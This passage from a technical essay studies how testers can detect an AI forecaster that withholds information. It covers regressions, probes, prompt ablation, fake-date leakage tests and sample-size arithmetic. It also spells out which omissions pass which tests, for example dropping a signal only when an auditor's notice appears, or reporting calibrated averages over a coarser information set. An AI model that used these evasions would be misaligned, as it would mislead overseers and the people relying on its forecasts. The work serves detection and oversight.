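To remove this trace, the system would have to recalculate its forecasts from the deadlines alone. It would then report 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for projects that missed the deadline and 0.44 for the others.

Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, gives an example from economics in which the same recalculation makes the difference. Suppose a variable depends on its last two values:

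y_t = α₁y_{t−1} + α₂y_{t−2} + ε_t

A forecaster uses only the last value of a series in which each value depends on the previous two, with weights α₁ and α₂. If it keeps the weight α₁, its errors are predictable from the last value, because that value also carries some information about the one before. If it uses α₁/(1 − α₂), which is the correlation between successive values, it passes the Mincer-Zarnowitz test. With α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 0.2, this second weight is 0.625, and a forecaster that used 0.5 would have a Mincer-Zarnowitz slope of 1.25.

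### Dropping the warning only when a cue is present

A system might use the warning for some projects and not others. Suppose half of the files contain a notice that an auditor will review the forecast, and that the notice is unrelated to the warning and to lateness. The system reports m when there is no notice and 0.5 when there is one.

Write a = 1 for files with the notice and 0 for the rest, and code the warning as w = +½ if present and −½ if absent. Then m = 0.5 + 0.2w and f = 0.5 + 0.2w(1 − a), so

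m − f = 0.2 · a · w

The predictable error is the product of the cue and the signal. A regression on w, a and their product gives a coefficient of 0.2 on the product and zero on everything else. (If the tester codes the warning as 0 and 1, the notice also gets a coefficient of −0.1, but the product's coefficient is unchanged.)

Simpler tests reveal less of the omission. The notice alone doesn't predict the errors, because the errors with and without a warning cancel. The warning alone has a slope of 0.1, half of what it would be if the system dropped the warning in every file, because the system drops it only in the half that have the notice. If only 5% of files had the notice, the slope would be 0.01. Two other tests don't reveal the omission at all. The Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is exactly 1, and the forecasts are calibrated, with projects given a 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4 chance of being late running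 late 60%, 50% and 40% of the time.

Economists use product terms to test for forecast errors that arise only under certain conditions. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) regresses the bank's forecast error on its previous error and on that previous error multiplied by an indicator of the prevailing state. The study found a systematic bias in the forecasts using state-dependent tests.

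Coibion and Gorodnichenko also found that how much forecasters underreact to news varies with conditions. Underreaction in US forecasts fell substantially after a few quarters of recession and then gradually returned. Forecasters also showed little underreaction shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Coibion and Gorodnichenko attributed to the shock's visibility. An omission that depends on a cue can therefore result from changes in attention and need not be deliberate.

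### Correct averages from a smaller information set

The reports of 0.56 and 0.44 based on deadlines are the hardest of these misreports to detect. Projects given 0.56 are late 56% of the time and projects given 0.44 are late 44% of the time. The average error is zero whether or not the project missed its deadline, and the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 1. The errors become predictable only when the tester adds the warning:

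| | Missed deadline (forecast 0.56) | Met deadline (forecast 0.44) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| No warning | −0.16 | −0.04 |

Averaging over the deadlines, the error is +0.064 with a warning and −0.064 without one, so δ = 0.128.

This holds for any signal. Let I be everything the system knew and let H be a coarser information set, one that leaves out some signal x. The system reports the correct average given H:

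f = E[y | H]

Now take an honest forecaster that never had x, so that H is its entire information set. Under squared-error loss its best report is also E[y | H]. The two forecasters therefore give the same number in every case and make the same error e in every case. For any variable v that a tester might choose,

E[v · e] is the same for both.

The system that left out x and the forecaster that never had it have the same calibration, Brier scores and results in every regression, so no analysis of the forecasts and outcomes can distinguish them.

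For any signal in H, E[v · e] is zero, so both forecasters pass. The forecast itself depends only on H, so they also pass the Mincer-Zarnowitz test. Tests on revisions don't help either, provided that the system keeps leaving out x and otherwise remembers what it has used. When the tester holds x, the average error is

E[e | H, x] = E[y | H, x] − E[y | H]

which is nonzero whenever x would have changed the forecast. Both forecasters then fail by the same amount, so the tester still needs separate evidence that the system had x. A stand-in for x, such as a later email from the supplier, would work less well but could still reveal part of the pattern.

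*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), a paper on how to pool predictions, shows that a forecast is calibrated exactly when it is the conditional mean for some information set. That set can contain just the forecast itself, since calibration means that E[y | f] = f. An honest forecaster with only that information could therefore have given the same forecast. The paper acknowledges that forecasters may conceal some of what they know, and concludes that for someone combining their predictions "any unused information may as well not exist". That simplification is reasonable for pooling forecasts, but not for testing whether a system withheld something.

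A forecaster can use this to influence decisions. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses an expert who knows how outcomes arise, wants to sway a decision-maker, and must pass a calibration test. The expert's forecasts have to be correct on average, but they can be less informative than the truth. Suppose a manager halts every project forecast to have more than a 0.5 chance of being late. If half of the projects have a 0.6 chance and half have a 0.4 chance, honest forecasts would halt the first half. A forecaster that wanted them all to continue could answer 0.5 every time and remain perfectly calibrated.

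Leaving out the signal makes the forecast less accurate. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that the ideal forecast from a larger information set scores better than the ideal forecast from a smaller one, unless the two forecasts are the same. Under squared-error loss, the expected loss rises by the average of (m − f)². Reporting 0.56 and 0.44 raises the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.2464. Without a better forecast for comparison, though, a tester would have no reason to think that 0.2464 was worse than it should be.

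Models of rational but poorly informed forecasters rely on the same property. In both of Coibion and Gorodnichenko's information models, Clements notes, individual forecasts pass the Mincer-Zarnowitz test even when forecasters lack recent or precise information. Real forecasters often fail it. Clements tested forecasts a year ahead from 50 frequent participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and rejected efficiency for well over half of them for each of consumption, investment and output. Correcting the forecasts for this inefficiency considerably weakened the evidence that some participants were persistently more accurate than others. Much of the difference in accuracy therefore seems to have come from how participants used their information, and less from how much they had.

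### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed the BIN model, which divides forecasting performance into those three components. They introduce it with a forecaster who predicts whether two coin tosses will both be heads. The forecaster hears the results of two tosses without knowing that only one of them belongs to the pair, and answers 1 if both reported tosses are heads and 0 otherwise. These forecasts have a variance of 0.1875 but a covariance with the outcome of only 0.0625. The covariance measures information, and the remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

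The same arithmetic applies to the late projects. Bias is the average forecast minus the average outcome, so its sign is the opposite of the average error's. Information is Cov(f, y) and noise is Var(f) − Cov(f, y). Expanding the square gives

E[(y − f)²] = Var(y) + bias² − information + noise

and the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is information/(information + noise).

| Report | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
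|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| Lowered by 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| Halfway to the base rate | 0 | 0.0050 | −0.0025 | 0.2425 |
| Random ±0.1 added | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| Warning dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| Warning dropped on a cue | 0 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.2450 |
| Correct average by deadline | 0 | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.2464 |

Three of the misreports have a Brier score of 0.25, each for a different reason.

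The full model doesn't work with probabilities directly, because they can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes bias and noise hard to separate. Instead, it supposes that an event happens if a hidden variable Z*, the sum of all relevant signals, is above zero. Z* is normally distributed with variance 1. The forecaster's reading of the signals is another normal variable, Z, and the components are:

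- Bias: μ = E[Z] − E[Z*]
- Information: γ = Cov(Z, Z*)
- Noise: δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

(This δ is unrelated to the regression coefficient.) The model requires noise to be zero or more, so it does not naturally fit forecasts that move only halfway from the base rate. Their noise in the table is negative.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, using predictions made 30 days before each question was settled. They estimated that eliminating noise would cut the Brier score of ordinary participants by roughly half, and that removing bias and supplying the missing information would each cut it by about a quarter. They also found that the best participants' forecasts were too low in the last ten days or so. They suspected that these participants understated small probabilities on purpose to improve their chance of finishing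 first, but they could not confirm the motive with the model.

The information component is the most relevant one for a tester looking for omissions, and the hardest to interpret. It measures the signals that a forecaster uses, so it is low whether the forecaster lacked a signal, ignored it or withheld it. Correcting for noise can also lower it. Satopää and colleagues show that when a forecaster knows its reading is noisy and corrects for this, its forecasts look exactly like those of a noise-free forecaster with information γ²/(γ + δ). In the late-projects example, the correction changes the noisy reports of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The information falls to 0.01²/0.02 = 0.005, the same as for the system that drops the warning in half of the files.

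The model can measure the components only by assuming that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. A system that deliberately misreports breaks this assumption. If the system adds noise and doesn't correct for it, the model can still detect noise, but if the system reports calibrated averages, the model detects only a lack of information.

A lower information estimate is better evidence of an omission when every forecaster received the same material. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one language model with different scoring rules, gave them the same questions and news summaries, and applied the BIN model to their forecasts. The copies trained on the Brier score and on a logarithmic score were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653. But the estimated gain from information, as a share of the untrained model's Brier score, was 3.7% for the Brier-trained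 copy and 1.3% for the log-trained copy. The log-trained copy made up the difference mainly by reducing noise, with a gain of 2.6% compared with 0.4%. This contrast persisted when they trained each version three times. The log-trained copy apparently made less use of the summaries.

### Which tests detect which omissions

The numbers in brackets are the results for the late projects. In the last row, the system uses the deadlines and leaves out the warning.

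| Kind of omission | Test that detects it | Test that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Every forecast lowered by 0.1 | Average error (0.1) | Slope of the error on the warning (0) |
| Forecasts moved halfway to the base rate | Mincer-Zarnowitz slope (2) | Average error (0) |
| Independent noise of ±0.1 | Mincer-Zarnowitz slope (0.5) | Slope of the error on the warning alone (0) |
| Warning dropped, always 0.5 | Slope of the error on the warning (0.2) | Average error (0) and calibration |
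| Warning dropped only when a cue is present | Coefficient on cue × warning (0.2) | Mincer-Zarnowitz slope (1) and slope on the cue alone (0) |
| Correct average over a coarser information set | Slope of the error on the dropped warning (0.128) | Mincer-Zarnowitz slope (1) and slope on the deadlines (0) |

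## How can a tester establish what the AI knew?

As Zarnowitz noted, outsiders can almost never establish what a human forecaster knew. They can check that an agency published a statistic before the forecast, but not that a particular forecaster read it, and nobody can make a forecaster forget the statistic and try again. A tester can start a fresh copy of an AI system as often as necessary, change one sentence of its prompt and compare the answers. The tester controls the prompt, but not what the system learned in training.

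### Adding and removing a signal

A tester can measure how a signal in the prompt affects the forecast by including it at random. For the late projects, the tester could take files that contain a supplier warning, delete the warning from a random half, and compare the average forecasts for the two halves. Because the files are split at random, the difference measures the warning's effect.

This separates two things that an efficiency regression combines. Since the error is y − f, the coefficient on the warning is

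δ = (slope of y on the warning) − (slope of f on the warning)

The first slope measures the warning's predictive value, which is 0.2 in the example. The second measures how much forecasts differ between projects with and without a warning, and it can be misleading. The system that used only missed deadlines gave an average forecast of 0.536 for projects with a warning and 0.464 for the rest. The second slope is therefore 0.072, more than a third of the first, even though the system did not use the warnings. Deleting them would show this, because the forecasts would not change.

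The tester has to decide what a missing warning means. If the system may assume that a file without a warning comes from a satisfied supplier, deleting the warning should lower the forecast from 0.6 to 0.4. If the prompt states that the supplier's report is unavailable, the forecast should fall only to 0.5. The tester can also plant invented warnings to measure how strongly the system reacts to a warning. But invented warnings are unrelated to the outcomes, so the tester still needs real ones to find out how strongly the system should react.

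A tester can measure the effect on forecasts without knowing any outcomes, and with fewer cases than a comparison of outcomes would need. Yes-or-no outcomes at even odds have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the AI's answers to the same file have a standard deviation of 0.1, a comparison of outcomes needs about 25 times as many cases to be equally precise.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used this method on a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. The model answers open questions about future events and states the probability that its answer is right. They removed news articles from its prompts one at a time and compared the stated probability, averaged over three answers, with and without each article. It moved by more than 0.05 for 460 of 1,303 removed articles, though some of these shifts were probably chance because three answers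 give only a rough average. In 107 of the 460 cases, the model's written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt. A tester therefore can't rely on the written reasoning to find out which evidence moved a forecast.

Sarfati and colleagues also planted one misleading article in each of 489 prompts. In 81% of cases, the model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it. They concluded that the model treats any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. So a large effect shows that a signal influenced the forecast, but the model may have given it too much weight.

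If removing a signal has no effect, the system may not have seen why it mattered. Suppose the supplier's warning mentions only a part number, and another document shows that the project needs that part. The warning is in the prompt, but a system that doesn't connect the two documents has no reason to raise its forecast. The tester can add a sentence explaining the connection. If the forecast then rises to 0.6, the system can use the warning once somebody points out its relevance.

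### Asking another way

A tester can also ask a fresh copy of the system what the warning implies for the project. A correct answer shows that the system can work out the connection, but not that it did so when it made the forecast, because the new question draws attention to the warning.

Rewording a question usually changes an AI's forecast little. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that for most models, calibration remained stable when the prompt or the method of eliciting probabilities changed. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer without its usual reasoning. Its average confidence on each question was nearly the same as with reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A forecast that changes greatly when the tester rephrases the question is therefore worth investigating.

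Other tasks can be much more sensitive to the prompt. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. When the prompt began with four worked examples, it answered about 81% correctly. The examples came from different logical arguments, so they did not reveal the answers. The model could already distinguish most valid conclusions from invalid ones, but its tendency to say yes hid this.

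Changing the answer format can also create errors. When Villuri and colleagues asked a larger model to answer with arbitrary letters instead of yes and no, its preferences were almost perfectly wrong under one ordering of the options. A tester who saw only that version might conclude that the model was hiding its knowledge, when it had actually confused the labels.

### Facts from training

It is harder to establish whether a system knew a fact that was not in the prompt. A system that states the fact when asked knows it, but one that doesn't may still have it stored.

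In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers from each of three language models to each of about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then showed the models possible answers and asked whether each was true. The models' responses separated right answers from wrong ones better than their probabilities of producing those answers did.

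One question asked which company made the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. One of the models, Gemma, gave "BMW" a 76% chance of being its answer and "Volvo Buses" almost none. When asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave a probability of 98%, but it gave the same probability for "BMW Group". So when a model agrees with a suggested answer, the tester should check that it also rejects plausible alternatives.

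*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives the model less help, supplying only the first token (a word or part of one) of an answer for the model to complete. To check that the hint alone doesn't account for a correct answer, it compares the correct start with equally likely starts of wrong answers. It also cites a 2026 finding that frontier models are limited more by recall than by what they have stored. In an efficiency test, a fact that a model can produce only with a hint is weak evidence of withholding, because the model may have been unable to retrieve it when it made the forecast.

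### When the model already knows the outcome

Testers often use past events because the outcomes are already available, but a model may have learned those outcomes in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several other ways that information from after the forecast date can reach a forecaster.

The way a tester selects questions can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 who keeps only questions with known answers could include this one only if she had already died, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A forecaster that knows the date of the test can therefore deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend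 using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the date of the test.

Date-restricted searches can also return later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, and limited the results to pages dated between January and September 2024. One result carried a January date but highlighted the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Even a correctly dated page may rank highly only because later events made it important.

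A model's stated training cutoff is not reliable either. A version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly dated their meeting to 15 November. Paleka and colleagues could not rule out a lucky guess, since in October newspapers had discussed a possible visit. They suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

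Leakage usually makes an inefficient forecaster look more efficient. Suppose a system ignores supplier warnings and answers 0.5 for every project except a random half whose outcomes it has memorized, for which it correctly answers 1 or 0. It makes no errors on those, so the average error for projects with a warning falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and δ falls from 0.2 to 0.1. More generally, if a model has memorized a share λ of the outcomes, and which ones it memorized is unrelated to the signals and to the errors it would otherwise make, every coefficient on a signal is multiplied by 1 − λ.

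The Mincer-Zarnowitz slope can move away from its correct value of 1. Suppose the system vaguely remembers every outcome and moves each forecast halfway towards it, to 0.75 for late projects and 0.25 for the rest. The coefficient on the warning is again 0.1, but the slope is now 2, as if the system were too cautious.

Uneven memory can even produce a false alarm. News reports mostly cover events that happened, so a model may remember those best. If a forecaster uses the warnings correctly but also remembers half of the late projects and none of the others, its average error is −0.12 with or without a warning. A tester would conclude that its forecasts were too high, although it had used the files properly.

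### Fake dates

Some researchers try to prevent leakage by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether language models follow this instruction. They gave the model a date and the US interest rate, growth and inflation at that date, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They also told it to use no other knowledge from the previous three years or later. In a second prompt, they kept the same figures and cutoff but changed the date to February 2030. A model that follows the instruction has the same usable information in both cases, so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

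Eliseev and Seleznev used 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and collected 100 answers to each prompt. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. Given the figures for November 2008, all three models forecast lower values for all three variables under the real date than under the fake one. Given the figures for May 2021, they forecast higher growth under the real date. Both shifts were in the direction the economy took.

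These shifts don't prove that the models used the outcomes. In the answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read, the models mostly drew on events that they had been told to ignore but that happened before the forecast date, such as the early stages of the financial crisis. Clear use of later events was rare, but in a second test, which allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, Qwen3 supported an inflation forecast dated August 2008 by citing the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

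A model might also fail the test because it reacts to the year itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev tried dates up to 2035 with the same figures. The forecasts usually changed much less than they did between real and fake dates, although Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month. Passing the test would not rule out leakage, because a model could use the same forbidden information under both the real and the fake date.

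### Predicting the penalty

The remaining evidence comes from the model's internal states, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) works out what it means if someone can use such information to predict how badly a forecast will do.

Every probability forecast implies an estimate of its own penalty. Under squared-error loss, a forecaster that states f should expect an average penalty of f(1 − f), which is 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8. A loss predictor is a second model that estimates the penalty for each case. Its advantage is the amount by which its average squared error in predicting the penalties is lower than that of the forecaster's own estimate. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels by what the loss predictor can see:

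| The loss predictor sees | What an advantage reveals |
|---|---|
| Only the forecast | A failure of calibration |
| The forecast and the inputs, such as the project file | A failure of multicalibration |
| Also a representation of the case, such as the forecaster's internal states | A failure of multicalibration that includes functions of that representation |

Multicalibration here means that no function in a chosen class, which may include functions of the forecast itself, predicts the errors. The link between penalties and errors comes from an identity that holds whenever y is 0 or 1:

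(y − f)² = f(1 − f) + (1 − 2f)(y − f)

The actual penalty therefore differs from the forecaster's estimate by the forecast error times a factor that depends only on the forecast. Anyone who can predict this difference can also predict the error.

For example, suppose a system gives each project in a set a 0.8 chance of being late, and half of the projects have a warning. The true chance is 0.9 with a warning and 0.7 without. The system's estimate of its penalty is always 0.16, but the actual average is 0.10 with a warning and 0.22 without. A loss predictor that is given the warning can predict those two averages, for an advantage of 0.06² = 0.0036.

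To prove the general result, write S for the forecaster's estimate f(1 − f), L for the loss predictor's estimate, and α for its advantage. Expanding the squares gives

α = 2E[(L − S)(1 − 2f)(y − f)] − E[(L − S)²]

The last term can only reduce α, so the function c = (L − S)(1 − 2f) satisfies E[c · (y − f)] ≥ α/2. Therefore, a loss predictor with an advantage always identifies a pattern in the errors. Conversely, suppose a function d with values between −1 and 1 satisfies E[d(1 − 2f)(y − f)] ≥ β for some β > 0. Adding βd to the forecaster's estimate and limiting the result to between 0 and 1 gives a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². In the example, β is 0.06, which gives an advantage of exactly 0.0036.

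The method cannot detect predictable errors in forecasts of 0.5. At that value, the factor 1 − 2f is zero and the penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, so the forecaster's estimate of the penalty is always right. A system that gives every project a 0.5 chance of being late passes this test perfectly, even though the warning predicts its errors. An ordinary efficiency regression can detect these errors because it uses them directly.

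Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several penalties with blind spots in different places. For example, a tester could add 0.4 to the squared error whenever a project is late. The forecaster can't affect this addition, so it still does best by reporting the true probability, but the blind spot moves to 0.7. For a forecast of 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.49 with a warning and 0.41 without one, so a loss predictor can detect the omission.

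In experiments on bank marketing and credit default data, loss predictors had the largest advantage over models with large multicalibration errors and almost no advantage over well-calibrated ones. These loss predictors received only the inputs and the forecasts, so the experiments did not test loss predictors that use a model's internal states.

### What internal states add

A network computes its internal states from the prompt, so everything in them comes from the prompt or the network's training. As Gollakota and colleagues point out, a powerful enough loss predictor could reconstruct them from the inputs. They are useful because they show what the network has already computed. Researchers usually read them with a probe, a small and often linear model trained to predict something from the internal states. If a simple probe predicts the forecast errors and an equally simple model given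 only the prompt does not, the network has probably extracted information that the forecast leaves out. Another model's internal states would not support this conclusion, since they might contain information that the forecaster never had.

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, asked language models for statistics about regions and companies, such as a US county's unemployment rate, and trained linear models, called probes, to predict the same figures from the language models' internal states. For two of the language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the probes' rank correlation with the true figures was on average 16 percentage points higher than that of the written answers. The written answers did well on common statistics such as population and much worse on rare ones such as overdue mortgages. Probes trained on only 50 labelled examples did better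 than the written answers on nearly all variables. Answers from a model that reasoned at length before answering still did worse than the probes.

A probe can also learn the answer from its own training data. If the internal states show where a county is, a probe might learn from the labels that overdue mortgages are common in that area, even if the language model never knew this. Buckmann and colleagues reduced the problem by testing on counties in states the probe had not seen. Except on the company data, the probes also did better when the prompt named the statistic than when it named only the place, which suggests the models had retrieved something about the statistic itself.

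Gekhman and colleagues tested whether a probe could rank right answers above wrong ones for the same question. On average, it ranked 40% more pairs correctly than the best method based on the model's output probabilities (57% more for Gemma and 14% more for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

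Much of what looks hidden may be visible in the output probabilities. In the study by Villuri and colleagues, the small model always answered yes, but yes led no by more when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the cases by this lead placed a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time, compared with 96% for a probe of the model's internal states. Moving the threshold for answering yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to those states. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the ranking figures were 98.0% for the lead and 98.9% for the probe.

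Other recent comparisons also found small gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal states to output information raised the same ranking measure by 3 to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, but by less than half a point on a task where the outputs were already highly informative. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that internal states improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by about 3 points or less, which was within the variation between test samples. It notes that an answer's correctness depends on the world and need not be represented in the model.

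The results for forecasting are mixed. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether their 8-billion-parameter model's answers would turn out right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.4 percentage points for the probe and 9.3 for the model's stated probabilities, but the probe was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The main error in the stated probabilities was that those above 0.5 were too high, which a tester could discover from the forecasts and outcomes alone. For a different model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated probabilities did, by 11 percentage points after Sarfati and colleagues excluded cases in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer or its probability.

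### Readable signals and used signals

Probes can also recover answers from models told to conceal them. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, instructed eight models to give answers they knew were wrong to multiple-choice questions. The probe compared the internal states for the correct option with those for the wrong ones, using questions that the model had answered correctly under honest instructions. On new questions, it identified the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models did not know, it succeeded 28% to 40% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its success rate was similarly low when developers had removed the knowledge through further training. Dingeto warns that a model trained to disguise its internal states could defeat the method.

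A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the internal states and seeing whether the answer changes. Dingeto added the pattern associated with correct answers to the internal states for a wrong option. One model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the added pattern was random. The pattern therefore influenced the model's choices, but usually not enough to change the answer.

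For the late projects, a probe could probably detect a supplier warning almost perfectly, because the words are in the prompt. That would not show that the network had connected the warning with lateness. To test for that connection, a tester could train a probe to estimate the chance of lateness on files with other evidence but no supplier warnings, then apply it to files with a warning. If the probe's estimate rose to 0.6 when the warning appeared while the reported forecast stayed at 0.5, the connection would have come from the network, since the probe's training files contained no warnings.

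## When do the tests miss information that was left out?

A system that leaves a supplier's warning out of its forecasts makes predictable errors, but a tester with only a few resolved forecasts may not be able to tell the pattern from chance. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an omission when there is one. Researchers often aim for 80% power in a test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing was left out.

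### How many forecasts a test needs

With n independent forecasts, the estimate of δ in the regression e = c + δz varies from sample to sample. Its standard error is approximately

SE = σ / √(n · Var(z))

where σ² is the part of the error variance that the signal z does not explain. A test at the 5% level rejects efficiency when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimate is roughly normally distributed around the true δ, so 80% of the time it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below δ. For 80% power, δ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring this and solving for n gives

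n ≈ 7.85 · σ² / (δ² · Var(z))

In the example of the late projects, each outcome has a probability of 0.6 or 0.4, so its variance is 0.24. Half of the projects have a warning, so Var(z) is 0.25. If the system drops the warning entirely, δ is 0.2 and n is 7.85 × 0.24 / (0.04 × 0.25), or about 190.

| Omission | δ | Resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning dropped in every file | 0.2 | 190 |
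| Warning given half its proper weight | 0.1 | 750 |
| Warning dropped in one file in ten | 0.02 | 19,000 |

The required sample grows with the inverse square of δ, so occasional omissions are very hard to detect. Knowing when they happen makes them easier to detect. If the system drops the warning only in the tenth of files that contain an auditor's notice, a tester who suspects this needs about 190 files with the notice, or about 1,900 files altogether. Rare signals also require large samples. If only 5% of projects had a warning, Var(z) would be 0.0475, and detecting that the system always dropped it would take about 990 forecasts.

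A system can pass this test and still give the warning too little weight. With 190 forecasts and an estimated slope of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval for δ runs from about −0.14 to +0.14. That rules out a system that ignores the warning entirely, but not one that gives it half its proper weight. Wang and colleagues asked only 287 questions. Even with the best model's average squared error of about 0.17, a test on that many questions would have 80% power to detect a signal present in half of them only if the slope were at least about 0.14.

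### Removing the noise in outcomes

The tests need a large sample mostly because outcomes are random. A tester can avoid this randomness by simulating tasks with known probabilities. For example, a program could generate projects in which a warning raises the chance of lateness from 0.4 to 0.6, and write a file about each one. The tester then replaces the outcome y with the known probability m and regresses m − f on the warning.

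The remaining noise comes from the system's own answers. If their standard deviation is 0.1, their variance is 0.01, compared with 0.24 for the outcomes. Detecting that the system gives the warning half its proper weight then takes about 31 projects instead of 750. Detecting that it drops the warning in one file in ten takes about 860 instead of 19,000. If the probability is too complicated to calculate, the tester can run the simulation 100 times for each project and use the share of runs that finish late, which cuts the outcome variance to 0.0024.

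The files must contain enough information for the system to work out m, or the test will measure the system's ignorance of the simulation's rules. The results apply to real projects only if the system treats them the same way as simulated ones.

### Related questions and overlapping forecasts

The formula assumes that each forecast provides independent evidence. Suppose each supplier serves ten projects and issues a warning for all of them or none. If the errors of two projects with the same supplier have a correlation of 0.2, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 190 projects to about 530. In general, for groups of k cases the factor is

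1 + (k − 1) · ρ_e · ρ_z

where ρ_e and ρ_z are the correlations of errors and of signals within a group. If warnings varied independently from project to project, ρ_z would be zero and the sample would not need to grow. So a tester gains little from asking an AI system ten versions of a question that share the same evidence.

Forecasts with overlapping horizons cause a similar problem. If a system predicts inflation a year ahead every month, one surprise affects twelve consecutive errors. When monthly surprises are independent and equally large, 120 such forecasts measure the average error only about as precisely as 10 independent ones.

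Allowing for this dependence reduces false alarms but also reduces a test's power. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) compared growth forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a simple no-change forecast over 40 quarters. Three standard tests found a significant difference in accuracy, but four tests designed for short, dependent samples did not. One of the four divides the record into five consecutive blocks and uses only the block averages as observations. With so few observations, its statistic has to exceed 2.78 to be significant, instead of the usual 1.96, and it was 2.15. Shin and Schor recommend relying on the more cautious tests when the two kinds disagree, although they note that the block test may lack power.

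### Searching through many signals

A tester who doesn't know which signal the system left out may try many. The tester can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by dividing the 5% among the tests. With 20 signals, each test then uses the 0.25% level, and the estimate has to be at least 3.02 standard errors from zero. The 7.85 in the formula becomes 14.9, and the sample needed to detect the dropped warning rises from 190 to about 360. With 1,000 signals, the sample needed is about 580. The correction is therefore practical for large omissions, provided that the tester counts every signal tried, including those that showed no effect.

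Alternatively, the tester can search one set of forecasts freely and test only the best candidate on a second set. The search can then use a flexible method, such as a neural network that looks for patterns in the errors, and the tester doesn't need to count the patterns it considered. For the dropped warning, the second set needs about 190 forecasts. The first set must also be large enough for the search to pick the right signal, because testing the wrong one will find nothing, however large the second set is.

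### Evidence on power from simulations

Economists have measured the power of related tests by simulating data with known flaws. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) examines tests of whether known information predicts which of two forecasts will be more accurate. These tests resemble efficiency regressions, but the dependent variable is the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors.

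In one design, McCracken constructed the data so that two forecasts would be equally accurate if one of them averaged the last 175 observations, but had the simulated forecaster average only the last 25. The test detected the difference in accuracy in 7% of simulations with 25 forecasts, 20% with 175 and 77% with 1,000. In another design, the forecaster averaged 75 observations instead of 125, and the test detected the difference 14% of the time even with 1,000 forecasts. Detection rates were mostly below 25% in the smaller samples, though some mismatches between forecast horizons were easy to detect. The exact figures depend on these designs, but they show that a test can miss a real difference even with a few hundred forecasts.

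Large samples don't help if the errors cancel over time. Suppose a system gives the warning too little weight for a year and, after an update, too much weight for a year. The slope is then +0.2 in the first year and −0.2 in the second, and a regression on both years finds nothing. (A penalty that falls harder on low forecasts could hide an omission too, by pushing up the forecasts that a neglected warning should have raised.)

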